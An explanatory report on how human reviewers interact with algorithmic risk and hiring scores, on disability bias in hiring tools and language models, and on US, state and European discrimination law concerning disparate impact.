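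Access to the score didn't change the overall share of families investigated, but it changed which ones. Children whose scores were available had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six types of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. That result only just meets the usual standard for significance (p = 0.046), and the researchers had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them, so it needs repeating elsewhere.

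Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children, even after the researchers accounted for risk. With the score, teams investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children, and the researchers detected no increase in harm. This is encouraging, but only about 170 children in the trial were Black.

The teams did not simply investigate the highest-scoring families. Their notes suggest that the score saved them time on family history and led them to talk more about what had changed at home. Using simulations, Grimon and Mills estimate that letting the algorithm decide alone would have produced worse results, including disproportionate investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. They relied on simulations because the county could not legally or practically let an algorithm make the decision.

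### Following biased advice in experiments

Field studies rarely let researchers control how biased a tool is. In a 2019 online experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked participants to predict how defendants would behave before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also led them to make higher risk estimates for Black defendants and lower ones for white defendants. The participants were online workers with no legal training, and their only stake was a bonus for accurate predictions. But Albright's results show that real decisions can diverge by race in a similar way, at least across a whole state.

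In 2025, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington ran a hiring experiment with 528 people. Participants chose among equally qualified applicants for 16 occupations, and some saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to imitate a biased language model. People who saw no recommendations, or unbiased ones, chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, up to 90% of the time. Some did so even when they thought the recommendations were poor.

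Here the participants had no bias of their own for the model to correct, and they mostly followed its biased advice. The design made this easy because the applicants were equally good, so participants lost nothing by taking the advice. An Allegheny worker might hear a caller describe an injury that the score doesn't reflect, but a recruiter with two similar résumés has no such reason to reject the advice. Each decision can also look reasonable on its own, and the bias is visible only across many decisions, which a single reviewer may never see together.

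Taking a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing applicants made participants 13% more likely to pick those who went against racial stereotypes about the job. The improvement is modest, and a one-session experiment can't show whether it would last through months of screening.

### Order, display and time

A reviewer who sees the score first may look for evidence that supports it. Asking reviewers for their own judgment before they see the score should help. In the Colorado trial, a team member read out the whole allegation before anyone looked up the score, but every team worked in that order, so the trial can't show how much the order contributed. In a second experiment, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting a score, including one in which people made their own prediction first. Some improved accuracy, but participants used the score in a biased way under all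 of them.

The label attached to a score can matter as much as the score itself. In Kentucky, defendants with 5 points differed very little from those with 6, but officers described a 5 as low risk and a 6 as moderate. Albright (2025), the revised version of the Kentucky paper, estimates that after the reform this difference in label changed the chance of avoiding money bail by about 10 percentage points, even though the law made the same recommendation for both scores. If more members of one group fall just above a cutoff like this, the label turns a tiny difference in risk into a larger difference in treatment.

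A numerical scale can mislead too. In Colorado, a child with a score of 15 out of 20 had a 14% chance of removal, and one with a score of 20 had a 48% chance. The screen showed these percentages in a corner, but the teams seem to have discussed only the score.

Reviewers who are short of time may only glance at the result. Bail hearings in large US cities last two to five minutes, according to *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), and judges often have very heavy caseloads. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complicated tasks made people rely too heavily on automated advice, while accountability for their decisions reduced that reliance. Workers on the Colorado teams had to persuade colleagues and reach a unanimous decision. Grimon and Mills found that the score reduced disparities more in larger teams, although the county did not assign workers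 to teams at random.

### What it costs to disagree

An agency can discourage overrides by requiring a written reason or a second signature. When overriding is easy, people do it often. *Judging Risk* reports that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from up to 66% of the pretrial office's recommendations to release defendants.

The consequences of a visible mistake may influence judges more than the paperwork does. McKay points out that a judge who releases someone can be proved wrong, while nobody learns whether a detained defendant would have behaved if released. A judge worried about blame therefore has a reason to detain defendants. A recommendation to release weakens that reason, because the judge can say the decision followed official advice.

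Albright's results fit that explanation. Judges had already used the risk levels in about 80% of cases before the reform, so in most cases the main change was the recommendation. Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient bail 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. It also raised leniency by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanor charges, although judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from the checklist. The court records don't reveal the judges' motives. Virginia's results were similarly surprising, because its separate score for sex offenders could only lead to recommendations for longer sentences, yet their sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency.

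Making overrides harder would keep reviewers from adding their own bias, but it would also make them repeat more of the model's mistakes. Virginia's young defendants, for example, would have received much longer sentences. Allegheny compromises by requiring a second opinion when a worker wants to leave a very high-scoring child uninvestigated, but not when a worker wants to investigate a low-scoring one.

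### Cases the reviewer never sees

Suppose each of two groups has 100 applicants who could do a job well. A screening tool shortlists 70 of them in group A and 40 in group B, and a recruiter reads only the shortlist. Even a perfect recruiter can't select the 60 capable applicants from group B who were left off it. The recruiter could make the groups' chances equal only by rejecting 30 capable applicants from group A.

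Reviewers who see only what the system passes on can't correct its mistaken rejections. Employers, for example, rarely read rejected applications. Police who check face matches can discard a wrong face, but they can't recover the right one if it scored below the threshold. The child protection workers, by contrast, discussed low-scoring families as well as high-scoring ones. In Colorado, a child with no history at the agency could have a low score, but state law still required an investigation if the caller clearly described sexual abuse.

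Requiring a human to make the final decision therefore gives little protection by itself. It can make bias harder to trace, because the vendor can blame the reviewer, who can blame the score. Human review has worked best where reviewers had relevant information that the model lacked, saw the cases it rated low, and had time to discuss them. Even there, the evidence on race is limited to one small sample of Black children and one county without a control group.

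An agency can find out whether its reviewers help. It can record each score, recommendation and final decision, then compare override rates by group among people with similar scores. To see what the score adds, it can withhold the score in a random share of cases, as Colorado did. It can also send reviewers an unmarked random sample of the cases the system would have screened out and count how many they would have chosen.

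## Why do group statistics miss the need for disability accommodations?

An employer that checks a sample of rejected applicants may find capable people whom the test measured badly. Disabled applicants are especially at risk of this. A blind applicant may know the answers on a timed test but run out of time, because listening to a screen reader read the page aloud takes longer than reading by sight.

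The main remedy in US law is reasonable accommodation. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) requires employers to adapt a job or hiring process so that a qualified disabled person can take part, unless this would cause undue hardship. In hiring, this can mean more time, another format, captions or a different assessment. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) point out in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* that norms against race and sex discrimination center on equal treatment, while the ADA emphasizes accommodation.

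### Two people with the same score

Suppose a test of tax knowledge has 60 questions, a one-hour limit and a pass mark of 42. One applicant knows 90% of the answers but uses a screen reader and needs 90 seconds per question. Another knows 60% and needs one minute per question.

| What the employer does | Knows 90%, uses a screen reader | Knows 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Gives both the same test | 36 correct, fails | 36 correct, fails |
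| Lowers the pass mark to 36 | 36 correct, passes | 36 correct, passes |
| Gives the screen-reader user 30 more minutes | 54 correct, passes | 36 correct, fails |

No threshold can separate the two applicants on the original test, because they have the same score. Extra time corrects the score without changing the pass mark. A screen-reader user who knew only 60% of the answers would still fail, so the extra time isn't a bonus for being disabled. But if the job really requires answering a question a minute, extra time would hide whether an applicant can work that fast.

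Individual fairness, which requires similar treatment for similar people, has the same weakness if the employer measures similarity by test scores. In *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities*, Trewin (2018) sees promise in the approach because it doesn't require anyone to disclose a disability, but warns that a measure such as time taken can build the bias into the comparison.

### Equal selection rates with five people shut out

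Trewin, an accessibility researcher at IBM, imagines 1,000 applicants, 50 of them disabled, competing for 20 interviews. All take an online test that doesn't work properly with the assistive technology that five of them use. The employer could still interview equal shares of disabled and other applicants.

| | Applicants | Interviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not disabled | 950 | 19 | 2% |
| Disabled, no assistive technology | 45 | 1 | 2.2% |
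| Disabled, with assistive technology | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| All disabled applicants | 50 | 1 | 2% |

The impact ratio is 1.00, so it doesn't reveal the fault. Analyzing the five applicants as a separate group wouldn't help much either, because if each had a 2% chance of an interview, all five would miss out about 90% of the time. The employer could find the fault in minutes by trying the test with a screen reader.

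Even if an auditor finds larger groups, the disabilities within them vary in kind and severity, change over time and occur in combination. Two deaf applicants may need different accommodations if one signs and the other relies on captions. Trewin explains that a machine learning model may treat unusual people as noise, and that there are too many forms of disability to fix this by collecting a balanced dataset.

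Many applicants also keep their disability private, with good reason. Trewin cites an experiment in which mentioning a disability in a cover letter cut positive responses from employers by 26%, although the disability was unlikely to affect the work. The ADA generally bars employers from asking about disability before they make a job offer. However, *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) notes that other information can reveal a disability, just as it can reveal race, even if the employer never asks.

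The philosopher Nicholas Tilmes argued in 2022 that methods for removing bias tend to treat disabled people as more alike than they are. Tilmes accepts that these methods can reduce some disparities, but thinks fairness measures alone can't make hiring software accessible.

Statistics are more useful when the groups reflect what people need. Kassir and colleagues (2023) studied a hiring assessment taken by about 400,000 people, comparing those who used accommodations for colorblindness, dyslexia or ADHD with those who didn't. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found the methods used to reduce bias were effective. This is good evidence about three common accommodations, but it leaves out people who never asked for one or needed something else. Trewin recommends the standard bias tests wherever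 disability data exist. In *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities*, Guo, Kamar and colleagues (2019) call for studies of how each type of AI affects people with particular disabilities.

### The "screen out" rule

An applicant who challenges a neutral test for its effect on a racial group usually needs statistics about that group. The ADA can protect a single person, because it forbids employment tests and other criteria that screen out, or tend to screen out, "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities". The employer can defend a test by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but not if a reasonable accommodation would have let the applicant meet the standard.

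The ADA also requires employers to give tests in a way that measures the intended skill rather than an applicant's impaired sight, hearing, speech or manual skills, unless the test is meant to measure those. In the tax example, the screen-reader user could rely on both rules even if every other disabled applicant passed.

The applicant still has to show that the disability caused the low score, which is hard when the employer and vendor keep the scoring secret. Applicants also need to know what a test involves before they can ask for a change to it.

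In May 2022 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the ADA in employment, published guidance on how these rules apply to algorithms. The agency warned that a tool could screen out one disabled person even if other disabled people did well, and that steps to prevent race or sex bias would not necessarily prevent this. One example was a chatbot that rejected anyone with a long gap in employment, including someone who had stopped working to get medical treatment.

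The EEOC withdrew its documents on AI and workplace discrimination, including this guidance, after President Trump's executive orders on AI, the trade publication HR Dive reported in March 2025. Employers' legal duties didn't change, because the guidance had only explained the ADA, but employers and applicants lost an official explanation of how those duties apply to software.

Binns and Kirkham (2021) conclude in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness* that disability needs a fundamentally different approach to AI fairness than other protected characteristics do, because the law treats disability differently.

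### A deaf applicant's video interview

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a complaint against the software company Intuit and the video-interview vendor HireVue on behalf of a woman identified as D.K., who is Deaf and Pawnee and speaks English with a deaf accent. The following account comes from the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), and no agency or court is known to have confirmed it.

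D.K. had worked for Intuit during five tax seasons and earned a bonus each year. Early on, software that checked whether employees followed a script gave her low marks because it misheard her. Her supervisors said they couldn't correct the measure, and Intuit moved her from phone calls to text chats. The company later promoted her to a role supporting about 400 tax associates.

In 2024, her manager encouraged her to apply for a more senior post. Intuit invited her to a HireVue interview, in which a recording asks questions and the applicant records answers. She had already warned the company's accessibility team that the platform might exclude disabled applicants. The invitation gave a contact for technical support but none for accommodations. As an employee, she knew how to request one, and she asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in HireVue,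 but she found no such option when the interview began. She used her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes.

Intuit rejected D.K. and later sent her feedback advising her to give more concise answers and "practice active listening". She believes that HireVue's software wrote the feedback after analyzing her interview.

HireVue's chief executive told HR Dive that the complaint rests on a false assumption because Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment". Intuit called the allegations "entirely without merit" and said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates.

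The complaint makes two claims about the interview. One is that speech recognition probably misheard D.K. and lowered her score. The ACLU cites a study in which several such systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Such group statistics are useful because they reveal a fault in the tool before anyone applies. But they matter here only if speech recognition affected the decision, which HireVue denies. The feedback doesn't show whether it did, since a human reviewer could have given the same advice.

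The other claim, about captions, doesn't depend on whether AI or a person judged D.K.'s answers. If Intuit refused a reasonable request and she couldn't follow the questions properly, the company may have broken the law. Her emails with Intuit and a record of the interview settings could test that claim without data on any other applicant.

The ACLU filed the complaint with the EEOC and Colorado's civil rights agency. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an outcome.

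A newer complaint concerns a test that may reveal a disability. In October 2026, the ACLU (2026) asked California's civil rights agency to investigate Emotify, a Criteria Corporation test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU alleges that the test closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism, and that giving it before a job offer could therefore amount to an illegal medical examination. An employer would have to use a different assessment or show that the test isn't a medical examination, since giving applicants extra time wouldn't answer that objection.

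### The disability claims against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is a larger case over software that many employers use to screen applicants. Derek Mobley and three other job seekers allege that Workday's tools discriminated against them and people like them. Mobley's own claims concern race, age and disability. Workday denies the allegations.

Another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, also brought a disability claim. In March 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed an individual plaintiff's disability claim but allowed an amended version, according to HR Dive. Hughes then added details about proxies, alleging that hiring algorithms can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, and reject people for them. Her allegation resembles the EEOC's chatbot example.

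On June 22, 2026, Lin let the amended claim proceed. Workday had objected to the proxy allegations as a new theory the court had not authorized, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin ruled that the allegations fell within the permission she had given Hughes to amend. On a motion to dismiss, a judge decides whether a claim fails even if everything in the complaint is true, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. So Lin did not find that Workday's tools infer illness or that they rejected Hughes because of it.

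Hughes's allegation calls for a different remedy from D.K.'s. If a model marks people down for medical leave, the employer can stop using that information without any applicant having to ask. To prove the claim, the plaintiffs need evidence of what the tools do. But in May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data and refused to make the company hand it over, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. The plaintiffs could try to analyze applicants' records themselves, but those records may not show who is disabled.

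### Language models and CVs that mention disability

Glazko and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, ranked a CV lower when it mentioned a disability. They started with a graduate student's real CV and made a version for each disability by adding four related items: a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and membership in a student organization. GPT-4 compared each version with the original ten times for a research job. The researchers also tested a customized GPT-4 instructed to avoid ableism and value disability justice. The table shows how many times out of ten each model ranked the longer CV first.

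| Disability mentioned | GPT-4 | Customized GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" in general | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total, out of 60 | 15 | 37 |

The longer CV should have ranked first every time, since it had everything in the original and more. Extra awards unrelated to disability did not lower a CV's ranking in the researchers' other tests. The explanations GPT-4 generated for its rankings sometimes described the disabled candidate's research focus as narrower, although the research was identical.

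The instructions helped with deafness but not with depression, a difference that can't be seen in the total of 37. However, the study used only one person's CV and one job, so repeating each comparison ten times mostly measures how consistently the model judged that CV.

*The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (Kamruzzaman and Kim, 2025) tested the disability question that many employers include in application forms. Five models chose among three candidates who differed only in their answer: yes, no or prefer not to say. Every model most often chose the candidate who answered "no". Two models preferred candidates who declined to answer over those who disclosed a disability, while GPT-4o mini preferred those who disclosed. The researchers randomized the order of the candidates, but the models couldn't declare a tie, which can exaggerate a slight preference. An employer can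 avoid this bias by not giving the model the form.

The effect was smaller in the largest of these tests. Wang and colleagues gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions and human preferences selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without disabilities. But they selected women 13% more often than men, and Black candidates 8% more often than white candidates. In ten pairs of models, each with one model that had this training and one that didn't, the training more than doubled the disability penalty.

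In past experiments, employers gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. The models' penalty was smaller, but the two results are hard to compare because the employers were responding to applications for real jobs and the models evaluated artificial profiles. The models' penalty is also an average, and some models favored disabled candidates.

Models may also describe disabled people in demeaning ways whether or not they select them. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *ABLEIST*, had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers and found at least one form of ableism in 99.7% of those about disabled candidates. Their definition of ableism is broad enough to include a manager's remark that "with the right tools" disabled people can be as productive as anyone else, which is close to how an employer might explain an accommodation.

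Under all the CV and disclosure tests, a fair model ignores disability, or at least doesn't count it against anyone. That standard is reasonable for reading a CV, but it can't show whether the next stage is accessible. Intuit invited D.K. to interview based on her application, and her complaint is mainly about what happened after that.

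## Can the same result be lawful in one place and unlawful in another?

A complaint about a neutral test's effect on a racial group usually rests on statistics, unlike D.K.'s complaint about captions. What the statistics prove depends on where the employer is and who hears the complaint.

Suppose an employer uses a tool to shortlist 2,000 applicants for an office job. The tool has no information about race, but it gives a lot of weight to a college degree.

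| | Group A shortlisted | Group B shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a degree | 450 of 750 (60%) | 285 of 475 (60%) |
| Applicants without a degree | 50 of 250 (20%) | 105 of 525 (20%) |
| All applicants | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 390 of 1,000 (39%) |

The impact ratio is 0.78, just below the four-fifths rule's cutoff of 0.8. With groups this large, luck is a very unlikely explanation.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effects

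The United States and Europe both recognize two kinds of unlawful discrimination. One is treating a person worse because of a protected attribute, which Americans call disparate treatment and Europeans call direct discrimination. The other is using a neutral rule that disadvantages a group without a good enough reason. Americans call this disparate impact, and the closest European concept is indirect discrimination.

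The tool gives two applicants with the same qualifications the same chance, whatever their race. A legal case against it has to be based on its effects, unless the employer chose it to exclude group B.

The US Supreme Court accepted such cases in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company required a high school diploma and a passing score on a general intelligence test, which excluded Black applicants and employees more often. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. A case has three steps:

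1. **Disparity.** The applicant shows that a particular practice causes unequal effects. Here it is the weight given to a degree.
2. **Business necessity.** The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". It might have evidence that graduates do this job better.
3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** The applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity that the employer refuses to adopt.

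Suppose a one-hour work exercise predicts performance as well as the degree does, and would shortlist 48% of group A and 42% of group B. The ratio would rise to 0.88. The exercise costs $20 per applicant, or $40,000 in all, so it is debatable whether the exercise counts as equally effective.

Title VII therefore doesn't adopt any one of the statistical criteria. The disparity step compares selection rates, but a tool that fails the four-fifths rule can still be lawful if it meets the business necessity test, which depends on how well the tool predicts performance.

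### The federal government stops enforcing the effects test

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). The EEOC, which enforces Title VII and the ADA, then stopped pursuing disparate impact claims. The National Law Review reports that the agency's enforcement plan of June 4, 2026 formally puts intentional discrimination first.

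Five days later the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its guidelines were unconstitutional. These include the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The federal personnel office, OPM, cited the opinion when it removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations. In October the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants by criminal record (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*).

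The EEOC has now approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 guidelines too, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). The government's regulatory agenda had projected a January 2027 effective date. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC had said the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the guidelines.

### The case against liability for effects alone

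The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues mainly from incentives. The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race or to push others into doing so. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so an employer that can be liable for those effects alone has a reason to watch its numbers by race and adjust its decisions until those numbers look safe.

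The main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court ruled that discarding them was itself unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit. The Office of Legal Counsel infers that the threat of liability pushes employers toward race-based decisions even when they would not have been liable.

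The office reads the statute narrowly rather than concluding that it is void. Under this reading, unequal effects lead to liability only when they reveal a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, which changes each of the three steps.

| Step | Established approach | Office of Legal Counsel's approach |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The applicant traces the gap to the weight given to a degree | The applicant must also rule out outside causes and the employer's other practices |
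| Business necessity | The employer has to show that a degree matters for this job | The requirement is presumed to be job-related and fails only if it is irrational or arbitrary |
| Alternative | The applicant shows that the exercise works as well, with a smaller gap | If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins |

Under this approach, the hypothetical employer would almost certainly win, because a degree has some plausible connection with office work and the exercise costs $40,000 more.

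*Griggs* is the hardest case to reconcile with this reading. The office presumes that high school graduation requirements are job-related, yet the Supreme Court rejected such a requirement in 1971. The office replies that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, because the company had segregated its jobs and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. That describes the company fairly, but the Court decided the case on the basis that nobody had proved intent, and held that good intentions would not have made the requirements lawful.

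The complaint about paperwork is easier to accept. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection process has an adverse impact must justify it with a validation study, which requires 19 to 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study. A small company could find that harder to manage than the hiring itself. But simpler requirements would solve this problem without presuming that almost every test is job-related.

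Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes a rebuttal that a group of former EEOC officials published on July 1. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that doesn't mention motive. They also object that the office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's solo opinion in *Ricci* and on *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 case about drawing voting districts. They say the office offers no evidence that the established approach pressures employers into race-based decisions.

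The last objection goes a little too far, since *Ricci* is one example and hiring-software companies such as pymetrics do adjust their models to improve the ratios. The disagreement is about which kinds of adjustment are wrong. A company that stops counting an irrelevant degree changes the test for everyone, while one that adds points for group B treats applicants differently by race. The Office of Legal Counsel regards even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. If the Office is right, the incentive it describes is a serious constitutional problem, but if neutral improvements are acceptable, that incentive is part of the reason for the law.

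The former officials add that disparate impact is one of the few legal protections that make employers check whether automated tools create unjustified barriers. This matters because a tool like the hypothetical one can shortlist group B less often without anyone intending it, so a search for intent might find nothing.

### What the opinion leaves in place

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. It isn't a court ruling and doesn't change the statute, so private applicants can still sue under Title VII, as the job seekers in *Mobley v. Workday* have done. A judge can still treat the ratio of 0.78 as evidence. Employers will probably repeat the office's arguments in such cases, and only the courts can decide whether to accept them.

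The office doesn't address disparate impact claims about age, which rest on a different statute. It accepts that statistics can help prove a pattern of intentional discrimination. It also says that disparate impact law protects majority groups as much as minorities, so white applicants could challenge the tool if the figures were reversed.

Applicants will find these cases harder to bring without the EEOC's help. On December 8, 2026 the agency also voted 2–1 to end a 60-year-old requirement that larger companies report their workers' race and sex each year. WGAU's *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026) describes how such data supported a lawsuit against a waste company accused of rejecting qualified women as truck drivers. The company had about 50 employees and had employed one woman in four years. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argues that the reports encouraged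 employers to manage their numbers and that the agency can still demand data in an investigation. But investigators often used the reports to decide what to investigate. California and Illinois still require similar reports.

Other federal agencies are moving in the same direction. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau set out to remove the effects test from its credit discrimination regulation. In August 2026, the Federal Trade Commission gave up discrimination cases based on unequal effects, as reported in Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Mortgages are partly an exception, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers unequal effects, and an agency can't overrule that decision.

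### Five states, several different tests

State law can still apply to an employer that the federal government would leave alone.

| State | Rule for automated hiring tools | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Since January 1, 2026, employers may not use AI that has the effect of discriminating | Effects |
| California | Regulations in force since October 1, 2025 apply the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools | Effects or intent |
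| New Jersey | Rules adopted in December 2025 spell out the state's effects test and cover automated tools | Effects |
| Texas | An AI law in force since January 1, 2026 forbids using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully | Intent |
| Colorado | A new AI law takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Existing discrimination law |

Illinois also forbids employers to use ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group. Its AI provision doesn't set a ratio, so it leaves open how large an effect has to be to count as unlawful. In California, a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias, how good the tests were and what the employer did about the results. An employer that found the 0.78 ratio and then looked for alternatives would therefore be in a better position than one that never checked. California's employment regulations also adopt the federal guidelines of 1978, so the four-fifths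 rule may survive there even if the federal government withdraws it.

Under the Texas AI law, unequal effects alone are not enough to prove intent, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law. The hypothetical employer would probably not be liable under it. But an older Texas employment statute allows disparate impact claims, so the tool could still be unlawful.

From June 30, 2026, Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required users of high-risk systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court blocked its enforcement in April (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026), and in May the governor signed a replacement that drops that requirement (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

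From January, employers in Colorado will have to tell people about automated decision-making that materially influences major employment decisions, offer a process for human review of adverse decisions, and keep records for at least three years. *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*, by Argento, Gordon and Wang, summarizes these duties. The replacement law creates no new right for applicants to sue. If a tool breaks the state's existing discrimination law, the developer and the employer share liability according to fault, and neither can use a contract to pass on liability for its own actions. The bill's sponsors describe these terms in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

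The employer's location within a state can also matter. Under Local Law 144, an employer in New York City would have to publish the 0.78 ratio but could keep using the tool.

### Europe and Britain have no fixed ratio

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 prohibits neutral criteria that put people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at "a particular disadvantage", unless the employer has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. Britain's Equality Act 2010 similarly requires "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Once an applicant shows the disadvantage, the employer has to justify the criterion.

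No number separates a particular disadvantage from an acceptable one. The British case *Seymour-Smith* concerned how long employees had to work before they could claim unfair dismissal. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met the condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The European Court of Justice doubted that the gap was large enough by itself but said a smaller one could count if it persisted for years. In 2000 a majority of Britain's highest court found that this gap did count, but the government still won because the judges accepted its justification.

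A British applicant also doesn't have to explain why a test has unequal effects. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), candidates from ethnic minorities passed a civil service promotion exam at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they only had to show that the exam disadvantaged both their group and them individually. This helps people who challenge software whose workings are secret. In the hypothetical case the cause is obvious, but the applicant could bring a claim even if it weren't.

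The employer's defense would be harder in Britain than under the Office of Legal Counsel's approach. Choosing capable staff is a legitimate aim, but a tribunal would consider whether the employer needed to rely so heavily on a degree when it could have used the exercise. British courts have held that saving money can't by itself justify indirect discrimination. If the exercise works as well, its extra cost probably wouldn't excuse the employer in Britain, though it might under the Office's approach.

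Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell examined European case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). Judges decide case by case which group is at a disadvantage, whom to compare it with, how large the gap must be and what evidence to accept. They often rely on common sense instead of statistics. A developer therefore can't take a formula from the case law and build it into a system.

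The paper suggests giving courts a consistent set of figures instead. Its measure, conditional demographic disparity, compares a group's share of the people rejected with its share of the people selected, first overall and then among people who are alike in some relevant way.

| | Group B's share of those rejected | Group B's share of those shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 55% | 44% |
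| Applicants with a degree | 39% | 39% |
| Applicants without a degree | 68% | 68% |

The disparity disappears once the figures are adjusted for degrees. That would clear the employer if a degree were a fair requirement, but the parties disagree about whether it is. Although software can produce all three rows, a judge has to decide which one matters.

Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, developers of hiring tools will have to examine training data for possible bias, and employers will have to arrange human oversight. A company could comply with all of these duties and still have a tool that discriminates indirectly. The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the amendments of July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027. The EU's discrimination directives have applied to hiring for two decades and don't depend on that timetable.

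### A correction can break another rule

The employer could remove the disparity by lowering the threshold for group B until the tool shortlists 50% of each group. This adds 110 people from group B and brings the ratio to 1.00. But a rejected applicant from group A with the same score as one of those 110 could complain of unequal treatment. In the United States, that complaint would be strong because of the 1991 ban on different cutoff scores by race, at least if the tool counts as an employment test. A correction that satisfies an effects test in Illinois can therefore breach federal law.

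| Correction | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold for group B | Unlawful for employment tests | Unlawful as a general policy |
| Preference for group B between equally qualified finalists | Unlawful except under limited affirmative action plans | Lawful in some cases |
| Work exercise for everyone instead of the degree | Lawful, although officials may question the motive | Lawful |

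The British exception in the middle row is narrow. An employer can prefer a candidate from an underrepresented or disadvantaged group only if the candidate is as well qualified as the rival, the preference is proportionate, and the employer doesn't apply it automatically. Cheshire Police broke these rules by treating all 127 candidates who had passed its interviews as equally qualified, then giving preference to those from underrepresented groups. In 2019 a tribunal upheld a rejected white man's complaint. A tool that turns scores into pass or fail can lead an employer to make the same mistake, since two people above the threshold may be far from equally qualified. The European Court of Justice has also rejected automatic preferences for less qualified women.

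The American exception comes from two Supreme Court cases, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), which allowed some voluntary affirmative action plans. Both cases remain good law. But according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), the EEOC rescinded its guidelines on such plans in mid-2026, and employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

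Replacing the degree with the exercise is the safest of the three corrections, because everyone takes the same test. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court said an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. New Haven lost that case because it discarded the results after it knew who had passed.

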